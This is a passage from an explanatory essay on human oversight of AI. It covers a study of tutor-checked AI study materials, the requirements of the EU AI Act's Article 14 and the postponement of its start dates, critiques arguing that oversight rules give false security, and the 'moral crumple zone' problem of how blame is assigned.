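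Marks in the second half rose by 2.34 relative to the first, but more than two thirds of that difference came from a fall in first-half marks. Students may have moved revision time to the half with more material. The gains were concentrated among the weakest students, which fits Dang and Nguyen's argument that checking AI output is hardest for those who know least. But no group received the same materials unchecked, so the study cannot separate the benefit of the tutor's check from that of the extra podcasts and quizzes.

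The check took about half an hour a week, or two and a half hours in total, and would have taken no longer for 300 students. Expert checking therefore takes little time per person when many people will use the same material, but much more when a chatbot answers one tenant's question about one lease.

Students trusted the label because they trusted the tutor. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). Dang and Nguyen warn that people can keep trusting a label after the checking behind it has become careless, and suggest recording who checked what and when. Such a record would not guarantee that the expert did the checking, because the expert may delegate it to AI. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several OpenAI contractors hired to grade AI answers lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

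### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI. This includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses whether someone can get a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

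- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (the Act uses the term "automation bias")
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

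A provider could meet much of the list with a stop button and a manual that warns about automation bias. Warnings may not achieve much, since in Sánchez's review, serious errors in AI advice misled even the physicians who had taken a course on AI. The provider also has little control over the reviewer's working conditions, since the employer decides how much time each file gets. Article 26 covers part of this by requiring the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

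Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and does not require anyone to test whether they catch errors. The World Economic Forum article argues that a law can guarantee people the chance to intervene, but not that they can still tell when to do so.

### When the duty applies

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July.

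| High-risk systems | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, exams and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only if their design later changes significantly |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including existing ones | Compliance by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

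A company that starts using a hiring system before December 2027 may therefore avoid the duty as long as its design stays much the same.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards for how providers should comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly provided more time.

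The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, and now only have to take measures to support their learning. The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and regulators interpret this to include decisions that get only a token human review.

### Whether oversight rules give false security

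*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk-assessment tools in the United States. Some of the policies restrict decisions made without human involvement, while others require a person to make the final decision or give it "meaningful" review.

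Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore make it acceptable for governments to use faulty algorithms, because officials and the public assume that a person will catch the mistakes. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter likewise says that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

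Suppose a benefits agency's algorithm would make 100 wrong decisions a year, and a redesign would cut this to 40. The agency skips the redesign because a caseworker will review every decision. If the caseworker catches 30% of the errors, 70 remain, so claimants are worse off than they would have been with the redesigned algorithm and no caseworker. Doing both would be best, leaving 28 errors.

Supporters of oversight rules can reply that these rules need not replace other safeguards. Article 14 refers to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Imperfect review is then still worth having, as long as nobody uses it as a reason to skip the redesign.

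A different defence of human oversight is that people do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) note that lawmakers also want a person involved for other reasons, such as protecting the dignity of those affected and having someone justify the decision. Green accepts that treating people as individuals takes human judgement, and doesn't want to abandon oversight or ban algorithms. But a caseworker who signs a decision without reading it doesn't give the claimant individual attention or a reason for the decision.

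Green's alternative is "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify that use in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. If the algorithm violated basic rights or could not be trusted, the agency could not use it, even with a person in charge.

Requiring evidence that reviewers can do the job would make it harder to rely on untested ones. The evidence would need to come from people with skills and workloads similar to those of the actual reviewers, since trials with rested experts are a poor guide to how people perform in a busy office. Margondai and colleagues similarly propose that regulators set measurable standards, including detection rates, intervention rates and requirements to maintain competence.

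### Who takes the blame

In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described how the person nearest to an automated system may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. In a passage quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Elish argues that the main causes lay in the interaction between the pilots and the automation, which no certification covered. The autopilot had not failed in any way that its certification recognised, so investigators could attribute the malfunction only to the pilot.

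The Uber crash in Tempe is less clear-cut. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises Elish's objection that the car's manufacturer, the software's developer and the state that allowed the tests escaped responsibility. The driver, who was not watching the road, was clearly at fault. But the US National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber for failing to guard against its drivers' complacency, which decades of research had made predictable.

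*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) recommends judging whether blame is fair by asking whether the job demanded too much of the person or gave them conflicting duties. People often blame the operator because the operator's failure to step in is the easiest cause to see, and claimants may sue the operator as the easiest target.

Another approach is to measure how much the person could have changed the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes role responsibility (a person's assigned duties) from causal responsibility (their actual contribution to the outcome). *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the model to a control room where the alarm system is so much more accurate than the operator that the best policy is always to obey it. The operator then adds nothing, so their causal responsibility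 under the model is zero. This is a good reason not to punish an operator for following an alarm that turned out to be wrong, though it doesn't excuse someone who ignores an obvious fault.

Elish's argument is compatible with the evidence that accountability makes people check more carefully if people answer only for what they control. Suppose a benefits office gives caseworkers two minutes to check files that need twenty. It is fair to hold a caseworker responsible for missing a wrong name on the first page. The manager who set the limit should answer for errors that take longer to find, and the supplier for faults it knew about and did not disclose. Comprehension audits apply a similar principle, since a failed audit halts the team's work without punishing individuals.

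Sharing responsibility can also let each party blame the others, so that nobody answers for the harm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls this a culpability gap and recommends making shared responsibility traceable to particular people and institutions at each stage. In the benefits office, that would mean recording who set the two-minute limit and what evidence they had that two minutes was enough.
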